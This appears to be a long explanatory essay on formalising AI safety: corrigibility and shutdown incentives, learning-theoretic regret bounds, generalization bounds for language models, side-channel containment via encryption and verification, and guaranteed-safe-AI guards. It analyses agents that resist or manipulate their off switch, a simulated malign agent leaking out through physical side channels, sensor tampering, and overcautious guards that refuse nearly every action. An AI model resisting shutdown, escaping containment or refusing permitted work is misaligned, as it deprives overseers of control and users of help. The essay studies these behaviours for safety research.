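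Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007) that theorems and proofs about cryptographic security are often of limited relevance and can mislead. In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2013) they examined the definitions themselves. The standard definition of a secure digital signature, for example, requires that nobody can forge Alice's signature on a new message. It doesn't rule out Bob creating his own key under which Alice's existing signature passes as his. In 2015 Andrew Ayer found that this attack broke a draft of the protocol that Let's Encrypt planned to use for issuing website certificates.

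Oded Goldreich defended the field against the first of these papers, and the field's record does support exact definitions. Researchers could see exactly what the definitions guaranteed, so they could find and repair what was missing. But they also had decades of attacks to learn from, most of which did limited damage.

The word "fairness" turned out to cover several requirements. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that a program used by American courts wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders much more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect predictor can meet both standards in all their natural forms.

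Suppose that, in each of two groups of 1,000 people, a program flags 70% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of those it flags do reoffend. In the first group, 300 people reoffend, so the program correctly flags 210 people and wrongly flags 140, or 20% of those who don't reoffend. In the second group, 500 people reoffend, so it correctly flags 350 and wrongly flags about 233, or 47% of those who don't reoffend. A designer can prove that the program is fair in the sense that the 70% and 60% rates are the same for both groups, while a critic can prove that it is unfair in the sense that people who don't reoffend are more likely to be flagged if they belong to the second group.

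### Corrigibility and the off switch

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to define corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave a broad description that included not deceiving people and, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes, repairing safety measures that break. They also gave a narrower list, without honesty or repair, for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, ensure that any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

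Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, gives the agent a bonus when someone presses the shutdown button, equal to the utility it loses by shutting down. If the agent expects a utility of 0.9 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, the bonus is 0.9, so it gains nothing by stopping anyone from pressing the button.

Soares and colleagues found that a simple version gives the agent a reason to get the button pressed. In that version, the bonus is the utility the agent expects given that nobody presses the button. Suppose an agent manages an investment that yields 1 if the market rises and 0 if it falls, with equal probability. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the market falls, no press means the market rose. The bonus is therefore 1, and the agent gets 1 in either case instead of 0.5 on average. We can remove this incentive by basing the bonus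 on what would have happened in the same market without the press.

Even then, an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working. If building the button into a successor would lower the agent's utility by a thousandth of a unit, the agent will leave it out. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer that agents have an incentive to protect, and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, outside forces may be strong enough to break the layer. The paper sometimes uses "corrigible" as shorthand for meeting six properties it defines, so the proof doesn't establish whether those six are enough to satisfy the informal requirement.

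The off-switch game, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, assumes the agent is uncertain about what the human wants. Suppose an action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and only the human knows which. If the agent acts at once, the expected utility is 0.4. If it switches itself off, the utility is 0. If it waits, the human allows the action only when it is good, and the expected utility is 0.7. The agent therefore prefers to let the human decide whether to switch it off.

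This incentive depends on the agent's uncertainty and the human's reliability. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.7 − e, so a human who errs more than 30% of the time is no longer worth consulting. An agent that is 99% sure the action is good expects 0.98 from acting and 0.99 − e from waiting, so it bypasses the switch if the human errs more than 1% of the time. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the result also assumes the agent is already trying to maximise the human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure.

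Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives counterexamples in which the designers make a mistake in the agent's prior or its set of possible reward functions. Suppose a bug leaves out every reward function under which a certain action is harmful. No command can then convince the agent that the action is harmful, so it treats an attempt to switch it off as human error. The incentive to respect the switch may therefore disappear when the designers have made a mistake, which is when people most need it. Carey argued for systems whose obedience depends on one small, verified component rather than the whole prior being right.

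An agent with a correct prior can also resist shutdown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist. If an agent knows something important that the human can't see, it may expect the human to switch it off at the wrong moment.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) rewards obedience directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five parts: waiting for human approval, leaving the off switch as it is, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can outweigh violating the safety conditions. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy always waits for approval, whatever the agent and the human each know.

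The definitions are exact enough for us to look for counterexamples. The second part of the utility penalises any change in the probability that the switch works. It therefore penalises repairing a broken switch as much as breaking a working one, although the original informal idea included repair. The truthfulness part gives the maximum score whenever everything the agent says is true, so an agent can get that score by saying nothing or by mentioning only the facts in favour of its plan.

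Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are independent. A corrigible agent may wait for approval of a harmful plan and get it, and an agent that ignores its off switch may still do only good. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi adds two conditions from work by Carey and Everitt: the human must switch the agent off whenever its action has a lower expected utility than shutdown, and shutting down must not be harmful on average. The first condition is demanding for someone supervising a more capable system.

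The theorem for many rounds assumes that each of three safety margins exceeds 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible reward per round. The smallest margin is always below the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of M because the weights are in decreasing order, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent gives the current round more than 8/9 of the total weight. It therefore cares little about the future, and concern for the future is a large part of why an agent would resist shutdown. Increasing the weights doesn't raise this limit on γ, because M increases with them.

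In slides about the work, Nayebi says that corrigibility is no longer hazy and can be improved now that it has a formalization. He is right that it can now be improved, since a few lines are enough to show that the formula penalises repair, whereas people could argue about the informal idea indefinitely. But independent definitions of corrigibility have not converged as definitions of computability did. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that Thornley requires an agent not to try to cause the pressing of its button. The paper drops this requirement because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. An agent that warns its operators about its own faulty plan would fail Thornley's test if it was trying to get them to press the button. Like the dispute over fairness, this disagreement is about what people want, so a better proof won't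 settle it.

### The Hippocratic principle and changed beliefs

Kosoy's Hippocratic principle uses the user's beliefs to judge whether an AI has made things worse. If those are the user's beliefs after the AI acts, the AI can meet the requirement by persuading the user that a bad outcome is good.

We could use the user's initial beliefs instead. But suppose the user wrongly believes that a medicine is dangerous, and the AI presents sound evidence that it is safe. The user changes their mind, takes the medicine and recovers. Judged by their initial beliefs, the AI has made things worse in expectation.

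If the AI chooses what evidence the user sees, it is not enough to compromise by starting from the original beliefs and updating them on that evidence. Suppose there are twenty equally good studies of the medicine, and each of the ten favourable ones doubles the odds that the medicine is safe, while each of the ten unfavourable ones halves them. All twenty together leave the odds unchanged. An AI that shows only the ten favourable studies moves a trusting user from even odds to 1,024 to 1 without making a false statement. An ideal reasoner who knew how the AI selected studies would not be fooled, but the principle is meant for ordinary users.

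Kosoy's protocol limits such deception because the AI chooses only among plans that the user might have carried out, but this restriction is not part of the principle, so another algorithm could meet the same formal requirement without it. This is awkward for a method that keeps the requirements and treats algorithms as disposable, because some of the safety here comes from the algorithm. Either the requirement should include the restriction, or the definition should specify which changes to a user's beliefs are legitimate, which is much harder.

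### When machines write the proofs

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes frontier AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. Dozens of such problems were solved within a few months, and on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. AI has also begun to help with Kosoy's agenda by improving one of the regret bounds for incomplete models. The agenda may now progress much faster if a shortage of proofs was holding it back.

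Proving theorems faster does not improve the definitions they use. Lee's *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026) explains that a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs) establishes a formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of two lines of code in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. The formal statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, which makes a = b = c = 0 a counterexample.

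Similar gaps have appeared in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Xena counted about 38 results, out of 290 with Lean code, where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that many of the informal and formal versions diverge "in subtle or significant ways".

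For some theorems, a proof is evidence that the formal statement captures the intended one. The company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the difficult ones. Xena considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. A wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list, which would make the statement false and impossible to prove.

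If a designer accidentally weakens the definition of safety, an alignment theorem usually becomes easier to prove. An AI that tries many definitions until it can prove one of them will therefore tend to find definitions that require too little, such as one that uses an incomplete model so broad that every policy has zero regret.

People may publish a proof without noticing that its formal definition fails to capture the informal requirement. For example, an author who doesn't know why a safety definition contains a certain condition may drop it to make a proof work. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warns in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI makes it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. Each submission to the 2027 conference must include a video in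 which an author explains the work. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

The same AI systems could also test definitions. A researcher could ask one to find a system that meets a proposed definition but still harms its user, or a safe system that the definition excludes. Such a search might quickly have found that Nayebi's formula penalises repairing the off switch. Someone would still have to recognise this as a fault, which requires knowing what the switch is for.

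## From a theorem to a running AI system

Suppose researchers have agreed on a definition of safety and proved that a learning algorithm meets it. Their proof is about a mathematical procedure, and someone still has to build a system that runs that procedure fast enough to be useful. Most AI companies build large neural networks, which are quite different.

### Computing the policy

In 2018 Kosoy distinguished two levels of computational feasibility. An algorithm is weakly feasible if its running time grows polynomially with the number of hypotheses, and so roughly exponentially with the length of the correct hypothesis's description. It is strongly feasible if it takes polynomial time for the full hypothesis space. If each hypothesis is a string of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ of them. A weakly feasible algorithm may check them one by one, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion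 per second. A strongly feasible one might need only a million (100³) steps.

Kosoy's delegation algorithm is weakly feasible because it updates and plans for one hypothesis at a time. The known strongly feasible algorithms with guarantees cover only narrow cases, such as environments with few states. Even a world of 100 objects, each with two possible states, has 2¹⁰⁰ states.

Kosoy wants to establish first what an agent can learn at all, then what it can learn with weak feasibility, and finally what it can learn with strong feasibility. In the meantime, she accepts designs that would need a "miracle" like deep learning to run efficiently. Finding the exact weights of a neural network is NP-complete in general, yet training works well in practice. This suggests that her designs might also run efficiently, but the training methods that work lack the guarantees she wants.

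Traps make planning hard even when every hypothesis is simple. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that with traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. For example, an agent might start a reactor by pressing "up" or "down" at each of 100 steps. Under each hypothesis, three particular presses, such as up at step 4, down at step 17 and up at step 60, would each make the reactor permanently safe. If the agent makes none of them, the reactor is destroyed at the end of the sequence.

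Say there are 430 equally likely hypotheses of this kind, each with only 102 states. Until the reactor becomes safe, the agent learns only that it isn't safe yet. A plan is therefore a fixed sequence of 100 presses, and its chance of success is the share of hypotheses in which at least one of those presses works. Finding the best of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences is an NP-hard problem called maximum satisfiability. Pressing at random succeeds seven times in eight. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing a noticeably better chance of success is NP-hard, even when some sequence works under every hypothesis.

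If the agent could rebuild the reactor, it would need at most two attempts. It could press up every time in the first and down every time in the second, since every hypothesis contains at least one up or one down. The problem is difficult because the agent has only one attempt, and it gets harder as the number of steps and hypotheses grows. With only three or four hypotheses, a computer could easily find the best plan.

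*Learning Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK AI Security Institute, calls for guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware of leading AI companies. It suggests looking for a prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets an agent plan optimally in time polynomial in their description length.

### Waiting for the guarantee

A modern computer can easily keep track of a million hypotheses, but the horizon in the delegation theorem grows with the sixth power of their number. With the same illustrative constants as before, getting regret below 0.1 with 2²⁰ hypotheses requires a horizon of about 4 × 10⁴² steps, or about 10²⁶ years at a billion steps per second.

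A faster computer doesn't help if the agent has to wait for the world to respond. Kosoy complained in 2018 that most known regret bounds have a "trial and error" form, meaning the agent must collect data for many times as long as the environment takes to reset or to settle after a change. If the effects of a decision take a year to fade and the bound requires a thousand such cycles, the guarantee takes effect after a thousand years. She expects a good learner to extrapolate from its model of the world instead of waiting for each cycle to finish, and hopes to prove better bounds for environments with fast processes nested inside slow ones.

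A human advisor is also too slow to choose single actions for an agent that acts ten times a second. We could treat each two-second stretch as one action, but with two buttons there would then be 2²⁰, or about a million, possible actions. An advisor who makes the best press 20% of the time, independently at each step, would get a whole stretch right about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. The horizon in the theorem is inversely proportional to that probability, so it would become about ten trillion times as long. Kosoy recognised this problem and called for a better way to schedule control between the agent and the advisor.

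### Generalization bounds for neural networks

No useful regret bound covers the neural networks that companies deploy. Learning theorists have made more progress on generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a trained model does on new examples than on its training examples.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give a simple version. Let the loss on each example be between 0 and 1, let m be the number of independent training examples, and let B be the number of bits needed to describe the trained model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

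loss on new data ≤ loss on training data + √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

For one model chosen in advance, the chance that the training data understates its average loss by more than t is at most exp(−2mt²). But training uses the data to choose the model, and among many candidates some will fit well by luck. We therefore divide the permitted failure probability δ among the models, giving a model described in B bits a share of δ · 2^(−B). Setting exp(−2mt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives the formula.

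With a million examples, δ = 0.05 and a 1,000-bit model, the error rate on new examples can exceed the training error rate by at most 1.9 percentage points. For a network with 100 million weights of 16 bits each, the limit is about 2,355 percentage points, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that classical bounds based on other measures of complexity also often give limits above 100% for deep networks, because of the number of parameters.

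In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a small network with random weights that recognised handwritten digits, according to the history in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025). Lotfi and colleagues extended such bounds to language models in 2024 by compressing the models drastically. Finzi and colleagues report that the first method for doing this compressed the models more than a hundredfold and severely reduced their performance. A bound for a compressed model also may not hold for the original.

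Finzi and colleagues got better results by counting each token (a word or piece of a word), rather than each document, as a data point. They tested their bound on the Pythia family of models. Typically, a model's average loss on its training text is about 2 nats per token, which is like choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Under the bound, the average loss on new tokens can be at most about 1.8 nats higher, which is like choosing among 45. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is informative. But it applies only to a new next token after fixed preceding text, so it doesn't cover a model writing a whole document, which requires continuing from its own mistakes.

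Progress has been uneven. For GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* gives an upper bound on loss of 14.84 bits per token. That is only 0.78 bits better than random guessing, which has a loss of 15.62 bits, while the model's measured loss was 7.37 bits.

Two papers from 2026 prove guarantees much closer to measured performance by fine-tuning a fixed model and counting only the bits that describe the change. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked with a model of 4 billion parameters. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then trained a student to imitate it while changing very few numbers. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy in mathematics, programming,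 general knowledge and database queries was 6–11% below the students' measured accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's. By their formula, with 456,285 training problems, a change described in 5,000 bits lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while one of 5 million bits would lower it by about 220. They could not get a non-vacuous bound for the same model with the usual fine-tuning method.

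Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, studied models that judge whether another AI's answers are safe. They could adapt a judge with 8 billion parameters using a change that takes as few as 80 bits to describe. On a collection of about 300,000 labelled answers, their best method guaranteed error rates of at most 17–23%, depending on the model, while the bound for ordinary fine-tuning was 100%. However, their method's actual error rates were 2.1–6.7 percentage points higher. The proof also requires that the original judge not depend on the examples used for the guarantee, which developers may find hard to establish if those examples were public before the judge was trained.

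Testing a finished model on new examples is a simpler way to get this kind of assurance. With 10,000 of them, we can be 95% confident that the model's true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, however many parameters it has. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) notes that the best generalization bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from held-out data. But generalization bounds let us use every labelled example for both training and the guarantee, and they also help explain why a model generalizes.

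Neither a generalization bound nor a held-out test covers behaviour under changed conditions. Lamb and colleagues' guarantee applies only while the judged model, its settings, its instructions and the users' requests stay the same. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail if the deployment data differ from the training data, unless labelled examples of the deployment data are available.

These limits are severe for alignment. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of cases, and these are all the cases about one dangerous chemical. Someone who asks only about that chemical gets a wrong verdict every time. AISI points out that infinitely many functions can fit the same training data and differ elsewhere, so a model could behave well throughout training and pursue a harmful goal after deployment. An agent's own actions can also lead it into situations that its training data didn't contain. Continually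 training the agent on what it encounters reduces this problem, but AISI notes that the resulting regret bound is an average, so it still allows individual errors. Proofs about a particular trained network are another option, but they don't show what the next training run will produce.

### Compositional learning theory

Kosoy hopes to connect regret bounds to deep learning through compositional learning theory, the study of learning from patterns built out of simpler parts.

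An arbitrary rule with 30 yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output is a table with more than a billion entries, and knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. But if the rule is a tree of 29 two-input operations whose arrangement is known, there are only 16 possibilities for each operation, so 116 bits describe the whole rule. By the simple generalization bound, about 17,000 examples are then enough to bring the gap between the error rates on training examples and new ones below 5 percentage points. Outside alignment research, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues present a similar idea in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*. They call a function compositionally sparse if it combines a manageable number of simpler functions that each depend on only a few inputs, and they propose that this property explains why deep learning succeeds on problems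 with very many inputs.

The rule is still hard to find despite its short description, because searching all 2¹¹⁶ possibilities is infeasible. Kosoy therefore wants a language that builds hypotheses out of parts and allows both fast planning and fast learning. One candidate, which she calls compositional polytope-MDPs, has two operations. One combines parts of the world that don't affect each other, and the other nests fast processes inside slow ones. A world of 100 separate lamp machines has 2¹⁰⁰ states, but an agent that can treat the machines separately has only 100 two-state problems to solve. Computing the best policy in this language takes polynomial time. As of 2023, Kosoy still listed proving regret bounds for the language as future work.

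Kosoy's first rigorous result in this area, in *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), is about prediction. The learner can give several answers at once, and they count as correct if one of them is right and the true hypothesis rules out none of them. The second condition prevents the learner from always listing every possible answer. Kosoy proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible limit on mistakes over N rounds is either a constant, √N or N, depending on the hypothesis class. In a million rounds, that means a fixed number of mistakes, about a thousand, or no useful limit. In a forum post about the paper, Kosoy called the framework potentially useful but said she was more optimistic about other approaches to compositional learning.

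An explanation of deep learning could help with the systems companies already build. Kosoy thinks the theory might instead lead to competitive algorithms with strong guarantees, but these would help only if companies adopted them. She has suggested that transformers, the networks behind most language models, may already learn with the kind of prior she is looking for. Still, she doesn't prioritize deep learning theory, because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough might make AI more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe.

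### Unintended output channels

The theorems in Kosoy's agenda treat an agent as something that affects the world only through its chosen actions. A computer also gives off heat and radio waves, and its power use and running time vary. The evolved oscillator picked up signals from nearby computers through a channel its designers had not planned. Security researchers have also made ordinary computers broadcast data by radio using software alone.

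If the AI's reasoning contains a malign hypothesis, an agent simulated within that hypothesis could attack the AI. Kosoy argues that a regret bound covers attacks through the AI's normal outputs. Even if it does, it doesn't cover attacks in which the simulated agent exploits a physical side effect or corrupts the AI's software from inside.

In 2018 she proposed running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version of the RSA cipher encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. It turns 3 into 27 and 5 into 26. Someone who multiplies 27 by 26 and keeps the remainder after division by 33 gets 9, which is the encrypted form of 15, so they have multiplied 3 by 5 without decrypting anything. RSA can do this only for multiplication, but in 2009 Craig Gentry found a scheme that also handles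 addition, which is enough to run any program.

Without the key, the numbers inside such a computer look random. A simulated agent could send a message by radio only if the computer's emissions depended detectably on what the agent was thinking, and anyone who could detect that dependence would have broken the encryption. The argument assumes that the encryption withstands quantum computers and that no accessible physics allows computation more powerful than theirs. It also requires keeping the key well away from the machine.

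The main drawback of encryption is that it slows the AI down. If it did so by a factor of 10,000, a one-second computation would take almost three hours. Kosoy worried that the slowdown could make an aligned AI uncompetitive. She thought it might be tolerable if hardware were plentiful when the right algorithms were found, or if a government project had far more computing power than anyone else.

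Her alternative was formal verification, in which engineers model the software, the hardware and its immediate surroundings, and prove properties of the model. They would have to prove that nothing running inside the AI can corrupt it, and that very little information can leave except through the intended outputs. Kosoy thinks that reducing this leak to zero is probably physically impossible. Even a leak of one bit per second adds up to about four megabytes a year. She would also need an argument that an aligned AI can defeat a hidden opponent limited to so little bandwidth, and she didn't know what it would look like.

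### The precedent of seL4

Engineers have verified real software, though on a much smaller scale. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines, behaves only as its specification allows. The proof rules out whole classes of common bugs. The work took about 20 person-years, including developing tools.

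The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, about 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to assume that the compiler was correct. Another proof showed that one program can't read another's secrets through data stored in the kernel, but it didn't cover information leaked through timing. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks in which a program times its own access to memory to work out data it should not be able to read. seL4's proofs were still mathematically valid, but their model of the hardware left out the processor behaviour that the attacks exploited.

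AI systems that write proofs have probably made formal verification much less laborious, but a proof still needs a specification to prove the system against. The engineers who verified seL4 could write down what a kernel should do. Engineers could similarly verify the program that multiplies a neural network's weights, but nobody has a specification of what the weights should do.

### Checking the assumptions of the delegation theorem

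The table lists the conditions that would have to hold for the delegation theorem to apply to a running AI system, and how far anyone could check each one.

| Assumption | Could anyone check it in practice? |
|---|---|
| One of the agent's hypotheses exactly describes both the environment and the advisor. | Only for simple devices whose designers know every way they can behave. In the open world, this is almost certainly false. |
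| There are finitely many states, the agent sees which one it is in, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. | Partly. Experimenters can look for violations in a simple device, but most real situations have hidden details. |
| The reward is a known function of the state and represents what the user wants. | People can inspect the function, but no test shows that it includes everything the user cares about. |
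| The advisor never enters a trap, whatever the state. | Not fully. Even if the risk were one in a thousand per trial, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no disaster in 3,000 independent trials. |
| In every state, the advisor takes some long-run optimal action with probability above ε. | Yes in small games, where a computer can find the optimal actions. For harder tasks, often nobody knows what they are. |
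| The advisor is available at every step, and handing over control has no effects of its own. | Availability is easy to check. The second part is never exactly true, because at the very least the advisor remembers what happened. |
| The horizon is long enough for the theorem to apply. | Yes, by calculation, if the hypotheses are small. To know the size of the bound, someone must also work out the constant C from the proof. |
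| The computer runs the algorithm correctly and uses random numbers that the environment can't see. | Mostly. Engineers can verify the software, but they have to rely partly on testing for the hardware. |
| The computation affects the world only through the agent's actions. | No. Engineers can measure and reduce the side effects they know about, but they can't show that there are no others. |

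## Guarantees that bound harm using a world model

Most conditions in the delegation theorem are about how an agent learns and who advises it. Other researchers try to certify each of a system's outputs, regardless of how the system learned. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests alone can't provide the assurance people expect of aircraft or nuclear plants. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

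A guaranteed safe system, in their definition, has three components besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI or its output against both and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because its output takes effect only after passing the verifier's check.

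### One decision in three parts

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. Suppose a laboratory's AI proposes a sequence for an enzyme that breaks down plastic. The world model predicts which protein the sequence produces and what that protein does in the human body. Where biologists are unsure, the model can give a range of probabilities. The specification might allow synthesis only if the chance of serious harm to people is at most one in 10,000. The verifier looks for the highest chance of harm that the model allows. If it can prove that this chance is at most one in 50,000, the machine makes the DNA. If the best bound it can prove is one in 300, the machine does not make the DNA, even if the sequence is harmless.

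The model's accuracy limits what the proof can guarantee. If the model is wrong about one sequence in 1,000, and could miss any danger in those cases, the strongest possible guarantee is that the risk is at most about one in 1,000. That is ten times what the specification allows, and a better proof won't lower it.

Errors also accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps but 37% after 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. They also suggest monitoring for signs that the model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup controller ready to take over.

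### Grades of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales have different lengths.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
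| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against known models | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks supplying some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
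| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Eventual full coverage, starting where failures seem likeliest |
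| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains untested at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. A single system can mix levels, for example by using very rigorous models of its own sensors and weaker ones of the people around it.

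The case for a separate world model is that it may be simpler than the AI. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is very hard to interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues think the same may be true elsewhere, but they call this an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Yoshua Bengio, one of their co-authors, wants to learn the world model from data. The data will usually fit many theories, so a guard has to weight each one. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the risk of harm from an action under each is 0.1%, 0.2% and 80%, respectively. The probability-weighted average risk is about 0.9%. A guard that allows any action with an average risk below 1% would allow this one, even though it will probably cause harm if the least likely theory is true.

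In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove a bound for a guard that, like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, listens to the most cautious theory that is still plausible. The guard ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Let p* be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the chance of failure that we are willing to accept. If α < δp*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action x,

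P(harm | x, true theory) ≤ max P(harm | x, theory),

where the maximum is over the theories the guard has kept. In the example with three theories and α = 0.005, the guard keeps all three, puts the risk at 80% and rejects the action.

The proof uses the fact that, although misleading data can lower the true theory's probability, the chance that it ever falls below δp* is at most δ. While that probability stays above α, the guard keeps the true theory in its set, because the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1. The highest risk estimate in the set is then at least the true risk, whereas an average over the set can be lower.

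The theorem assumes that the list of theories is finite or countable and includes the true one, and that the guard computes the probabilities exactly. It doesn't assume that the data are independent, so it allows for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. The designer also doesn't have to settle on one definition of harm, since different theories can interpret the word differently.

The condition on α is hard to apply because nobody knows p*. Under a simplicity prior, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe would have a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰. For δ = 1%, α would then have to be below about 10⁻³², and nearly any theory that the data had not refuted could block an action.

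This caution can let the guard reject even the first attempt to tamper with the sensors. Suppose "harm" means actual harm under one theory and whatever the sensors record as harm under another. The two theories agree as long as the sensors work, so data from before the tampering can't separate them. If α is small enough, the guard very probably keeps both, and it can then reject the attempt if tampering is harmful under the first theory.

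### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guards on a ten-armed bandit that explodes if a reward is too high, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features raise the reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and each guard blocks any arm whose estimated risk exceeds a limit.

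With α close to 0, the guard rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a guard that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment illustrates the trade-off, but it doesn't show that the cautious guard is an improvement. The theorem guarantees 99% reliability here only if α is below about one in 100,000.

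Even a guard that used the true risks allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

A practical guard would also have to estimate the probabilities with a neural network, because calculating them exactly usually takes too much computation. The agent that proposes the actions might then learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

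### Harm bounds and regret bounds

A harm bound limits only the probability of specified bad events, so a guard that rejects every action satisfies it. An agent that never acts can still have very high regret. The regret bound guarantees more, but it requires a utility function that covers everything the user cares about.

The two also differ in when they apply. A regret bound lets an agent make mistakes while it learns, and the delegation theorem needed millions of steps before it guaranteed anything useful. Bengio's bound holds from the first action, because a guard with little information can refuse many actions. This is safe only if refusing is harmless, which is not the case when, for example, a patient needs treatment.

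Bengio and colleagues suggest making the guard less overcautious by adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The design would then rely on an advisor again, which would raise the same question of how far to trust them.

### A predictor without goals

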